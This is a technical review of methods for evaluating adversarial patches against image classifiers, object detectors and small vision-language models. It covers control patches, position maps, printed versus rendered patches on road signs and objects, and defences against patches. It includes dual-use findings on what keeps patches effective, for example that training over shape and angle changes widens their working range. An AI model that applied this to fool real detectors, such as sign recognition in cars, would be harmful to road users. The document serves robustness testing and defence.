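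Liang and colleagues applied their measure to patches that hide a person from six detectors and five small vision-language models. The vision-language models draw a box around whatever a text prompt names. Each patch covered the middle of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. The conditional rates were 18 to 78% for the detectors and 9 to 58% for the vision-language models, so on many images the pattern had an effect that covering alone did not. The control also corrected a bias against models that draw tight boxes. When anything covers the person's middle, a tight box can lose too much overlap with the true box, while a looser box still passes.

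### Which studies used a control patch

The unaltered drawings in PS-GAN are the clearest control among the generated-patch studies. Li and Ji report no control for GDPA. The toaster photograph that Brown and colleagues used can't serve as a control, because they counted only "toaster" labels.

Pintor and colleagues pasted randomly generated patches into the same images for all 127 networks. A network's accuracy with these patches could be predicted almost exactly from its accuracy without a patch. Accuracy with the optimized patches was less predictable, and networks trained to resist faint noise did better than their accuracy without a patch suggested. Optimized patches therefore reveal differences in robustness that random patches don't. PatchMap uses two of these optimized patches, so its results probably aren't due only to the patch covering part of the photograph, but the random patches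 were not tested at each photograph's most vulnerable position.

Gu and colleagues ran a related test with ordinary corruptions. Corrupting 32 of the 196 squares, or 16% of the image, changed ResNet50's label on only 3.7% of photographs, while an adversarial patch filling a single square changed it on 30.6%. Most of the patch's effect must therefore come from its pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the corrupted squares were scattered and could still show some of the object.

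The same experiment makes one of Kimhi and colleagues' results look odd. Gu and colleagues' ResNet18 mislabelled 6.8% of photographs when 16% of each image was corrupted. Kimhi and colleagues report that a 10-pixel plate patch, covering only 0.2% of the image, changed their ResNet-18's label on 18% of photographs when placed at random positions. The pattern may still work after shrinking because ResNet-18 was one of the models used to make it. The image processing may also have changed some labels by itself. Running the same program with an empty mask would show whether it did, because the success rate without a patch should be exactly zero.

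A plain square is not always neutral either. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden faults in AI systems, compares optimized patches with black squares, random noise and a sign the model had not learned to name. In the background, black squares and noise had no effect at any size, while the unfamiliar sign had some. Elsewhere in the image, the sign and the noise became almost useless as the patches shrank, but black squares still succeeded in some of the attacks. An evaluator who tries only one colour could therefore misjudge the effect of covering part of the image. Other studies have used white, including *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), which compares attacks on detectors with a harmless white patch, and *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019), which uses a plain white paper square in a physical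 test.

Searching for the worst position makes the control harder to design, because with 7,744 positions to choose from, even a grey square will disrupt recognition somewhere on many photographs. An evaluator can place the grey square where the adversarial patch works best to measure how much the pattern adds there, and can search separately for the grey square's own worst position to measure how vulnerable the recognizer is to covering alone. PatchMap would need both controls before its 69% for a 10-pixel patch could count as evidence about the pattern.

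### Average, best-found and worst-case positions

The average over random positions estimates how often a patch works when nobody chooses where it goes. The worst case uses the most damaging position in each photograph, and measures what someone who could choose any position could achieve. A best-found position comes from a search that stops early or from a rule such as Kimhi and colleagues' segmentation method. The success rate at best-found positions is a lower bound on the worst case, so a patch that fails there might still succeed at a position the method missed.

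These measures can rank patches differently. On ResNet-50, the 50-pixel plate patch has a higher success rate than the guitar patch at random positions (39% to 32%) but a lower one at the best position (84% to 94%). What Kimhi and colleagues call ASR_q, the share of photographs on which a patch works at more than a fraction q of all positions, explains the reversal. The guitar patch misleads the network on more photographs when it only has to work at a small share of positions, and the plate patch does when it has to work at almost all of them.

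The formula for ASR_q divides by all 12,544 grid positions, although a 50-pixel patch fits inside the image at only 62% of them. If the other positions count as failures, a photograph would score only 0.62 even if the patch worked everywhere it fit. Anyone using the data should check how the program treats the positions where the patch doesn't fit.

A heatmap averaged over photographs can also hide the worst case. Suppose a patch works at 10% of positions on each of 100 photographs. If those positions differ from one photograph to the next, the heatmap shows about 10% everywhere, with no visible weak spots. If they are always the same, it shows 100% at those positions and zero elsewhere. The average success rate is 10% in both cases, and the worst case is 100% because every photograph has a position where the patch works. But someone could choose one position in advance for all photographs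 only in the second case.

Even PatchMap's worst case covers only two fixed patterns, three sizes and upright patches. A different pattern might work on the photographs where these two failed at every position.

### Would the maps hold for generated patches?

A map made by moving a finished patch shows where that pattern works. GDPA generates a new pattern for each image, so to map where its patches work, the evaluator would need to generate a new patch for every position. There is good evidence that the two kinds of map differ.

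Gu and colleagues mapped how well patches worked across the image by optimizing a new 16-pixel patch for each position. On ResNets, these patches worked best near the centre of the image, perhaps because central pixels influence more of the network's internal features. This held even for photographs chosen because their objects were in the corners. On DeiT, the patches worked about equally well everywhere, even when the object was in the centre. Kimhi and colleagues' fixed patches, by contrast, worked best on distinctive parts of the object. The two studies' patches differ in size as well as in how they were made, so the comparison is only suggestive.

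When Gu and colleagues moved finished patches instead, most stopped working. After a 16-pixel shift, which lined the patch up again with DeiT-small's grid, the success rate was about 8% on DeiT-small and 0.3% or less on ResNet50. *Patch-Fool* reports a similar pattern: patches made for the centre of an image still had some effect on neighbouring squares but little on distant ones. The moths from Yakura and colleagues' position search also worked mostly in the positions they were made for.

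The training positions matter for reusable patches too. Fendley and colleagues found that patches generally did best when placed by the same rule as in training. Pintor and colleagues trained theirs within 68 pixels of the centre, but about 40% of the positions where a 50-pixel patch fits on Kimhi and colleagues' grid lie farther out on at least one axis. Patches may therefore do poorly near the edges of PatchMap partly because of how they were trained, rather than because the network is robust there.

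An evaluator can still use such a map to choose starting positions for a generated patch, but a position with low success on the map isn't necessarily safe. At 50 optimization steps per position, re-optimizing the patch at every position would take 387,200 gradient calculations per photograph, while a grid of 25 positions, as in Li and Ji's test on faces, would take 1,250. The evaluator can then check whether those 25 positions rank in the same order for fixed and re-optimized patches.

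## Pasted patches compared with printed ones (AdvScene, 2026)

PatchMap's patches lie flat on finished photographs, whereas a printed patch is an object in a scene and looks different from every camera position. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) rebuilt real scenes as 3D models, put patches into them and compared the results with photographs of the same patches printed out. Overall success rates differed by less than one percentage point, partly because errors cancelled out. Beyond 3 metres, the method overestimated success by about 15 to 17 points. Other studies have found that patches lose much of their effect when printed, although in the largest set of photographs the printed patches also took up much less of the picture.

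### What a flat overlay gets wrong

A patch appears half as wide when the camera is 60 degrees to the side, and about a sixth as wide at 80 degrees. Distance reduces both its width and its height. A patch that is 200 pixels wide at 1 metre is 20 pixels wide at 10 metres, and only 10 if the camera is also 60 degrees to the side. At that size, most of the pattern's detail is lost, and something may also be hiding part of the patch.

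An evaluator who pastes the patch flat can miss all of this. Random rotation and resizing are not matched to the scene, so the program may paste a sharp, front-facing patch onto a sign viewed almost edge-on, where a real sticker could not look that way.

A program can calculate exactly how a flat patch on a flat surface should change shape, given the positions of four points of that surface in the image. A pasted patch gives misleading results when the program uses a simpler transformation or ignores lighting, blur or objects in front of the patch.

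### A scene made of soft ellipsoids

AdvScene's first stage turns photographs of a scene without a patch into a model that can be viewed from new positions. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues introduced in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). Software first compares the photographs, works out where the camera was for each one and produces a sparse cloud of 3D points. The method then puts a soft-edged ellipsoid at each point, with its own position, shape, orientation, opacity and colour. The colour can vary with the viewing direction, as it does on a shiny surface.

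To draw a picture, the program projects every ellipsoid onto the image, where it becomes a blurry oval called a splat. It sorts the splats by depth and blends them at each pixel:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ·αᵢ·Πⱼ(1 − αⱼ), with the product over all splats j in front of i

Here cᵢ is a splat's colour and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that the splats in front let through. Three splats with opacities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, from front to back, contribute 50, 25 and 25% of the pixel's colour.

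The program compares its pictures with the real photographs and uses gradients to adjust the ellipsoids, adding new ones where it needs more detail. Kerbl and colleagues needed 1 to 5 million ellipsoids per scene. The scene has to stay still so that all the photographs show the same objects in the same places.

### Attaching the patch

In the second stage, the evaluator chooses one picture, the anchor view, and uses an existing attack to make a patch for it. The third stage embeds this patch in the model. One view doesn't determine where the patch is in space, so a patch floating halfway between the camera and a sign could look right in the anchor view and then appear to slide off the sign as the camera moves.

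To prevent this, Yuan and Zhang fit a plane to the object's front surface and keep the patch's new ellipsoids close to it. They also recolour the ellipsoids already on the surface, without moving them. The loss penalizes differences from the patch in the anchor view, as well as changes elsewhere in the scene in that view and others. Without the new ellipsoids, the average colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333, because the old ones were too coarse for the pattern. When the new ellipsoids were not kept close to the surface, the patch matched the anchor view slightly better, but the depth error in other views rose from 0.124 to 0.135.

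The fourth stage renders the scene from other camera positions and runs the recognizer on each picture.

### The operational envelope

The result is the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which it succeeds:

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Θ is the set of conditions considered, and S(θ) is 1 if the patch succeeds under condition θ and 0 if it fails. Each θ consists of nine numbers. Three give the camera's orientation (yaw, pitch and roll), three give its position relative to the object (azimuth, elevation and distance), and three give the image's zoom, horizontal shift and vertical shift.

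Yuan and Zhang vary these nine numbers one at a time. They use 91 values of each, with three slightly different versions of every value, for a total of 2,457 pictures per scene. This leaves most combinations in the envelope untested. A patch may work from 30 degrees to the side, and also work at twice the original distance, yet fail when both change together. Testing every combination of ten values per number would take a billion pictures per scene.

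### How closely the renders matched the photographs

For the validation, Yuan and Zhang used seven real scenes, each with one main object. The objects were three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. They printed a targeted patch for each object, attached it and photographed it from many positions. For every photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the model from the same place. The recognizer was a vision transformer.

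They also tested an overlay, which transforms the flat patch to suit the camera position and pastes it onto a render of the clean scene. The table shows how often each version produced the target label:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
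| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The paper's main measure, consistency, is 100% minus the difference between the two success rates. Over all pictures, it is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlay. Both figures overstate accuracy because overestimates in some rows offset underestimates in others. A program that ignored the pictures and reported success at random 45% of the time would also score close to 100%. If we score the eight rows separately, AdvScene is off by an average of 6.3 points and the overlay by 19.0. AdvScene is therefore less accurate than its consistency score suggests, but its advantage over the overlay is larger.

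The overlay's worst error came in close side views, where it predicted success in 60% of cases but the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the overlay keeping a front-facing appearance that the real patch loses. That cannot fully explain the results, because the overlay underestimated success in six of the eight rows, and the printed patches did best at wide angles from 1 to 3 metres away. The rows may contain different mixtures of objects, which separate results for each object would show. The overlay's transformation was probably also inexact, since an exact one would have made the patch as narrow as the real one. A fairer baseline would calculate the patch's shape from points on the object's surface.

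Matching success rates also don't show that the printed and rendered patches succeed in the same pictures. Each photograph is paired with a render. If the printed patch works in half of the pairs and the rendered patch works only in the other half, consistency is 100% even though the two outcomes differ in every pair. The share of pairs with the same outcome would be a stricter test.

### Fifty-nine objects and 28 street scenes

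Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes from Waymo, recorded by cameras on cars. They relied mainly on near and medium distances, where the validation results had been best. By default, each patch covered 20% of its object. On CO3D they tested three classifiers and two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. On Waymo they tested only whether patches could hide traffic signs from the two detectors.

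On CO3D, targeted success peaked near the anchor view and fell sharply as the camera moved around the object or changed its distance. Success in one picture is therefore weak evidence that a sticker would work for someone walking past. Rolling the camera mattered little, since it leaves the patch's size and shape unchanged. Zooming out weakened the patches and zooming in strengthened them up to a point, which suggests that distance matters largely because it changes how many pixels the patch fills. Success also fell when the camera turned on the spot, but some of that decline may only be because the patch moved partly or fully out of view.

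Untargeted patches and patches that hide objects worked over a wider range. For these, Yuan and Zhang report the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the rate in the same views without it. If a detector misses a sign in 30% of distant views without a patch and 50% with one, the gain is 20 points. Subtracting removes errors caused by a difficult view, but not those caused by covering a fifth of the object. Removing those would also require a control patch.

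In the driving scenes, the curves were lopsided because the signs stand at the roadside and the anchor view was already oblique. Moving the camera one way made the view worse, while moving it the other way could improve it. The two detectors also failed under different conditions. An evaluator who compares them in a single view could find them equally vulnerable even though one is at risk over a much longer stretch of road.

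The patches also worked poorly outside the scenes they were made for. A patch made for a book in one scene produced its target label on books in other scenes hardly more often than no patch did. Brown and colleagues' toaster patch was trained on many photographs, so it might work better across scenes. Within a scene, larger patches worked more often but still failed at some distances and angles. Training over random changes of shape, size and angle widened the range of working distances and angles most, while training over blur and compression alone had almost no effect.

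### Colours that a printer can reproduce

Screens can show colours that printers can't, so patch makers often add a printability penalty, usually called the non-printability score, to the loss. The penalty grows as the patch's colours move away from a list of printable ones. In a common form, the penalty for each pixel is the product of its distances to all the colours on the list. With three printable greys at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel at 0.5 has a penalty of 0, and one at 0.7 has a penalty of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024.

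Yuan and Zhang used a list of 30 colours and tried weights of 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The success curves were nearly the same for all four, and the highest weight sometimes did slightly better. A penalty on total variation, which favours smooth patterns, also had only a small effect.

The test reveals little about the benefits of the printability penalty, only its drawbacks, because AdvScene's renders take the patch's colours from the digital file and so include colours that no printer could produce. Measuring the benefits would require printing patches made with and without the penalty. The drawbacks may also look small because the penalty was too weak to matter. If a pixel is about 0.6 away from each of 30 colours, the product of those distances is only about 0.0000002, so weighting it by 0.5 instead of 0.02 changes little. Yuan and Zhang don't specify whether they used this product or another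 formula, such as the distance to the nearest colour.

### APRICOT: photographs of printed patches

The most direct evidence comes from photographs of real prints. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches, and 20 volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of them in public places. The patches were meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The researchers optimized 20 patches for each of three detectors, directly on random photographs.

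The researchers also pasted each patch into 15 ordinary photographs. They counted a success when the detector reported an object overlapping the patch with a confidence above 0.3. The table shows the results on the detector for which each patch was made:

| Detector | Target label, pasted | Target label, printed | Any label, pasted | Any label, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
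| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing may not have caused these large drops, because the printed patches were also smaller. They typically covered about 2% of the image, compared with 5 to 25% for the pasted ones. Among patches that covered less than 10%, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the target label in 15% of the photographs and 7% of the pasted images. The difference in size could therefore explain the whole drop in Faster R-CNN's target-label rate. It explains less of the drop when any label counts, since the same small patches then succeeded in 41% of the photographs and 80% of the pasted images. Even within this group, the printed patches were generally smaller.

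The "any label" results also lack a control. Detectors often labelled the square patches as kites and the round ones as doughnuts or umbrellas, and they might do the same with any brightly coloured card.

APRICOT's photographs capture the effects of real printers, cameras, weather and bent cardboard, which no simulation fully reproduces. Each photograph shows only one patch, from one viewpoint and in one kind of light. An evaluator can run a new recognizer on the photographs, but testing a new patch means printing it and sending out photographers again. The volunteers didn't measure viewing angles, so annotators later judged them by eye.

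### REAP: patches rendered onto real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) lets researchers test any patch on 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, the program finds points on the outline and calculates how a flat patch on the sign would appear. It then adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the sign by replacing each pixel value P with αP + β, where α and β are calculated from how dark and how bright the sign is in the photograph. If a fifth of the sign's pixel values are below 0.10 and a fifth are above 0.45, β is 0.10 and α is 0.35, so pure white in the patch becomes 0.45.

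To check how realistic the rendered patches were, the researchers photographed 44 signs with and without a printed patch and compared the prints with the renderings. The average error in corner position was 1.13 with the full perspective calculation and 1.72 when the program only moved and resized the patch.

The researchers then compared the results on these signs with those from a simpler test, which pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. Against Faster R-CNN, a patch 10 inches square succeeded on 73% of the drawn signs and 39% of the real ones. The rates were 89% and 39% against YOLOF, and 57% and 28% against DINO, another detector. With two patches of 10 by 20 inches, the rates on real signs rose to between 82% and 86%. The simple test also didn't reliably show which types of sign were most vulnerable. The researchers made one set of patches on drawn signs and the other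 on real ones, so the gap between the two tests reflects both harder testing and harder training.

Lighting affected attack success more than shape did. Without the brightness adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, since an unadjusted patch can be much brighter and more colourful than anything else on a shaded sign.

The three methods allow an evaluator to vary different things:

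| | APRICOT | REAP | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Photographs of prints | Street photographs with rendered patches | Renders of reconstructed scenes |
| Can vary | Recognizer | Recognizer, patch, its size and its place on the sign | Recognizer, patch, camera position and zoom |
| Can't vary | Patch, viewpoint, light | Viewpoint and light in each photograph | Light in each scene |
| Includes printing | Yes | Only in the realism check | Only in the validation |

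### Light that a simple adjustment can't imitate

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested the same patches in print and digitally in one indoor scene with a few household objects. Changes in size and viewing angle had similar effects on both versions, although the digital patch was stronger. Changes in light affected the two versions differently. When the room became too bright for the camera's fixed exposure, the printed patch stopped working, but a matching change in brightness did not affect the digital one.

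Coloured light was also hard to imitate. The researchers trained a small network to find the digital colour adjustments that best reproduced the effect of a coloured lamp. In one example, the detector's average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the digital test made the patch look far more effective than it was. REAP would probably have the same difficulty, because its adjustment uses the same α and β for red, green and blue and so can't add a tint. AdvScene doesn't vary the light.

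Some patches lose most of their effect in print. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), pasted patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.88. Faster R-CNN's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with pasted patches and to 0.93 with printed ones. The printed patches kept only about a fifth to a quarter of the digital effect. AdvScene's printed patches did much better at close range, so evaluators can't predict printed performance by reducing every digital result by the same proportion.

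### From single pictures to a passing car

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports how published attacks performed against commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks always worked against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that a car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches, and these systems commonly keep signs in memory once they have recognized them.

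With such a memory, a patch meant to hide a sign has to work in every picture until the car has passed. If it had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each of 20 pictures, and the results were independent, the chance of hiding it in all 20 would be 12%. Neighbouring pictures are similar, so the real chance would be higher, but the operational envelope would still have to cover the car's whole approach. A patch that makes a false sign appear might need to succeed in only one picture.

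### What AdvScene leaves out

Yuan and Zhang limit their method to fixed, flat patches in mostly static scenes, so it doesn't cover patterned clothing that folds, screens that change or objects with an adversarial shape. They also leave out shadows, weather, motion blur and printing flaws. They test only recognizers that use ordinary colour images, without the radar or laser sensors a car may also have.

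AdvScene optimized the pixels of all its patches directly, for up to 5,000 steps from each of three starting points, instead of using a generative model. The patches in APRICOT and REAP were also optimized directly, so these studies can't show whether generated patches survive printing better or worse than directly optimized ones. Casper and colleagues' printed BigGAN patches kept more than half their effect, but those were the best ten of 100.

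AdvScene could test generated patches without changing its method, because its second stage accepts a patch from any source. A generator such as GDPA makes a new patch for every picture, but a printed sticker can't change as the camera moves, so the evaluator would have to choose one of the generator's patches, keep it fixed and measure its envelope.

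## Testing recognizers that have been defended against patches

Most of the recognizers in the earlier tests had no protection against patches. Developers can protect a recognizer by training it on patched images, removing patches before recognition, or using a procedure that provably gives the same label with or without a patch. The first two defences often raise accuracy under attack by tens of percentage points, but much of that gain can disappear when the patch maker accounts for the defence.

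### A game between recognizer and generator

Adversarial training teaches a recognizer the correct labels of attacked images. It needs new patches for every batch of images, so a fast generator such as GDPA's is useful. Li and Ji describe the training as a min-max game:

min over T, max over G of E[−log P_T(y | x_adv)]

The generator changes its weights to make patches that raise the recognizer's loss, then the recognizer changes its own weights to lower it. If a patch cuts the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.2, the loss rises from 0.11 to 1.61. The recognizer's next update might restore the probability to 0.6, which lowers the loss to 0.51, and the generator then has to find another weakness. If the generator's patches get stuck in the corners, as GDPA's did with a poor setting, the recognizer learns to resist a weak attack.

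Li and Ji tested the trained ImageNet recognizers with LaVAN patches, which GDPA training does not use. The table shows accuracy by share of the image covered:

| Training | No patch | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Against faint noise | 62.4% | 45.4% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| Against the grey-square search | 62.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| Against GDPA | 62.2% | 58.3% | 56.9% | 53.2% |

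GDPA training raises accuracy from 0.1% to 53.2% on images with patches covering 5% of their area, but lowers it by 14.4 points on clean images. By these figures, the trained recognizer makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 21% of the images contain such a patch. It could still be the better choice when patches are rarer, if an error caused by a patch is much more harmful than an ordinary one.

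The drop in accuracy on clean images may come partly from how Li and Ji trained their recognizers. They used only ten photographs per class, and accuracy fell by about the same amount with all three kinds of adversarial training. Their training formula also includes only patched images, so it doesn't directly reward correct labels on clean ones.

### Vax-a-Net and the choice of patch

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, had already trained recognizers against a generator that did not use this loss. Their generator is class-conditional: it takes a target class as input along with random numbers, so a single network can make patches for many targets, unlike a GDPA generator. They first trained the generator alone until about 80% of its patches worked, then alternated between training it and training the recognizer.

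The recognizer's loss has three parts:

L = J(patched image, y) + J(clean image, y) + 2·J(image of class c, c)

J is the cross-entropy loss, y is the correct label and c is the class the patch targets. The last part matters because a recognizer could otherwise defeat every "toaster" patch by never outputting "toaster", even for real toasters. Gittings and colleagues used the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million photographs. The clean accuracy of one network, Inception-ResNet-v2, rose from 78.8% to 80.3%.

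They tested the result with patches made by Brown and colleagues' method, which they had not used in training. They made some patches on the original network and others on the defended one. The table shows accuracy with patches covering 10% of the image:

| Network | Undefended | Defended, patches made on the original | Defended, patches made on the defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
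| Inception-v3 | 6.8% | 68.4% | 51.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 9.3% | 75.0% | 60.7% |

The defence appears to raise VGG-19's accuracy by 60 points if the patch maker ignores it, but by only 37 if the patches are made for the defended network. With patches covering 25% of the image, accuracy is 49.5% in the first case and 14.7% in the second.

Gittings and colleagues also took 126 photographs of objects with a printed patch meant to produce the label "potpie". They report that the defence cut the patch's success rate from 90.3% to 6.6%, but these figures leave out photographs given another wrong label. Across all 126 photographs, the success rate fell from 67% to 4%, and the share of correct labels rose from 7% to 56%.

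### Does training on one generator help against others?

There is good evidence that training a recognizer against one method of making patches also protects it against similar methods. The defended VGG-19 did about as well against patches made with a deep image prior (42.2%) as against those made by Brown and colleagues' method, although it had trained on neither. On faces, Li and Ji found that a recognizer trained against the grey-square search was 86.9% accurate against GDPA's patches, compared with 88.2% for one trained on GDPA itself, a difference of about 6 of the 470 photographs. But these tests all used unrestricted patterns, not the natural-looking patches that other generators make.

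Casper and colleagues trained recognizers on generated patches, which they made by adjusting BigGAN's activations. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, they prepared 1,024 images and altered half of them. Training on these images raised accuracy in telling the two classes apart by an average of 60 percentage points for pasted patches, and by 42 points across three kinds of attack.

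The 60-point rise in accuracy probably applies only to the attacked images. If half the test images had been clean and mostly labelled correctly, accuracy would have started near 50% or higher and could not have risen by 60 points. Casper and colleagues also don't say whether they tested on new images, so the network may have partly memorized the patches. They caution that training on one kind of attack doesn't guarantee robustness to others.

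Kumar and Agarwal found that classifiers trained to detect patches can be much less accurate on unfamiliar ones. They trained simple classifiers to tell patched photographs from clean ones, using one of the ten ImageNet-Patch patterns at a time. On new photographs with the same pattern, the best classifier was right about 99% of the time. On the other nine patterns, the best average accuracy was 77% for ImageNet and 80% for COCO, another photograph collection. All ten patterns came from the same method and the same three networks, so patches from an unfamiliar generator could be even harder to detect.

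### A robust model or a weak attack?

Li and Ji also claim that GDPA training protects against faint noise spread over the whole image. They tested this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes every pixel in small steps but never by more than ε. The table shows accuracy on faces, with ε apparently in steps on the 0–255 brightness scale:

| Training | ε = 0 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
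|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 44.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Against faint noise | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Against the grey-square search | 98.5% | 35.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Against GDPA | 98.9% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

Their explanation is that the patches used during training together cover the whole image, so their combined effect resembles whole-image noise. But the grey-square search also puts patches in many places, and training against it gave no protection from noise.

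The attack also appears to have been too weak. Raising ε from 2 to 16 lowered the GDPA-trained recognizer's accuracy by only 0.6 points, although the larger limit allows far more damaging noise. The reported step size was 20, which is larger than any ε tested if both use the same scale. In that case, with ε = 8, a pixel at the upper limit could only stay there or jump to the lower limit, never taking a value in between.

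The attack brought two of the other recognizers to 0% accuracy, so it can work. But an attack that works on one recognizer can fail on another whose gradients are less informative. Its success also depends on its settings. In a separate test with 20 steps and ε = 6, PGD succeeded on 81.5% of faces with the ordinary recognizer. With 300 steps, it reduced accuracy to 1.7%, even though ε was only 4.

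An evaluator can check the attack by continuing to raise ε. At ε = 128, the attack can turn every photograph into the same flat grey, so no recognizer of ten people can score much above 10% on a balanced test. If measured accuracy stays high, the attack is failing. The evaluator can also vary the step size and the number of steps, or try noise made on another network. If any of these lowers accuracy, the original result overstated the recognizer's robustness. Patch tests need the same precautions, although the patch has to cover almost the whole image before the recognizer is certain to fail.

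### Eleven defences tested on the same patches

Papers on defences often use different patches, sizes and positions, which makes their results hard to compare. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under common conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then pasted the patches into photographs to produce 94,000 images. Some attacks make the detector report an object that isn't there, but the main results are for attacks that hide people.

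Nine of the defences are empirical, meaning that they come without a proof. The table shows average precision for people, averaged over the detectors, and the lowest result for any detector and attack:

| Defence | What it looks for or uses | Average | Lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | | |
| NutNet | Blocks that a network trained on clean images can't reproduce | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
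| PAD | Regions that differ from their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training set | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Areas with sharp changes in brightness | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | Patches like those in its training set | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Patches like those in its training set | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually high entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
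| Zmask | Unusually strong activations in the detector | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | Differences that a diffusion model reveals | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |

The first three averages are within 0.6 points of each other, so the lowest result and the running time are better ways to choose between them. A defence can also lower the average under attack. YOLOv7 averaged 65.1% with no defence, but 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender.

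Developers often judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches, which Zheng and colleagues found misleading. Against one kind of patch, NAPGuard's masks overlapped the true patches by 49% and PAD's by only 21%, yet the detector's average precision was 68.2% with NAPGuard and 72.8% with PAD. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, and even a mask that covers the patch exactly may hide too much of the person.

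PAD did worse with printed patches. On 540 pictures that Zheng and colleagues took of 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels, many of the other defences outperformed it. PAD still found the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too.

### Why natural-looking patches get through

The defences seemed to help least against two kinds of natural-looking patch, one made with BigGAN and the other with a diffusion model. The table compares them with an unrestricted patch:

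| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 33.9% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| BigGAN | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Diffusion | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 84.6% |

SAC clearly fails to find the BigGAN patches. Its masks overlap them by less than 0.1%, compared with 21% for the unrestricted patches. But the raw gains in average precision exaggerate how much worse the defenses do on natural-looking patches, because those patches lower precision less and leave less to recover. If average precision without a patch were 90%, PAD would recover about 61% of the loss from the unrestricted patch and 59% of the loss from the BigGAN patch. NAPGuard would recover 72% and 47%, so it would still do worse on the natural-looking patch.

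With these four defences, the detectors also performed about as well against the natural-looking patches as against the unrestricted one, or better. A patch that evades a defence therefore doesn't necessarily reduce detector performance the most.

Earlier papers argued that the defences fail against natural-looking patches because these, unlike unrestricted patches, do not contain more fine detail than their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail in both groups and found little difference. They then calculated the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the features a neural network finds in two sets of pictures. The unrestricted patches were close to one another, and the natural-looking ones were farther away. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the defences fail because natural-looking patches differ from the patches the defences were designed or trained to find.

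This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five attack methods. If it is right, training on more varied patches should help.

### What training on more patches gains

Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their own dataset, which raised average precision by a mean of 15.09 points across the three defences and seven kinds of patch. The median gain was 8.0 points. The mean is much higher because SAC improved from 4.2 to 71.3% on one kind of patch.

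The results show that more varied training helps in general, but they provide little support for the explanation. Retraining did help with natural-looking patches, as the explanation predicts, and NAPGuard rose from 71.4 to 85.7% on the diffusion patches. But NAPGuard gained more, 16.8 points, on one kind that isn't natural-looking, and SAC gained less on the natural-looking patches than on the unrestricted ones.

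For five of the seven kinds, the defences had probably been retrained on the same patches used in the test. If each patch appears in 1,000 images, the 56,400 training images would include 600 per patch, leaving 400 of each for testing. The test would then show these same patches in new photographs.

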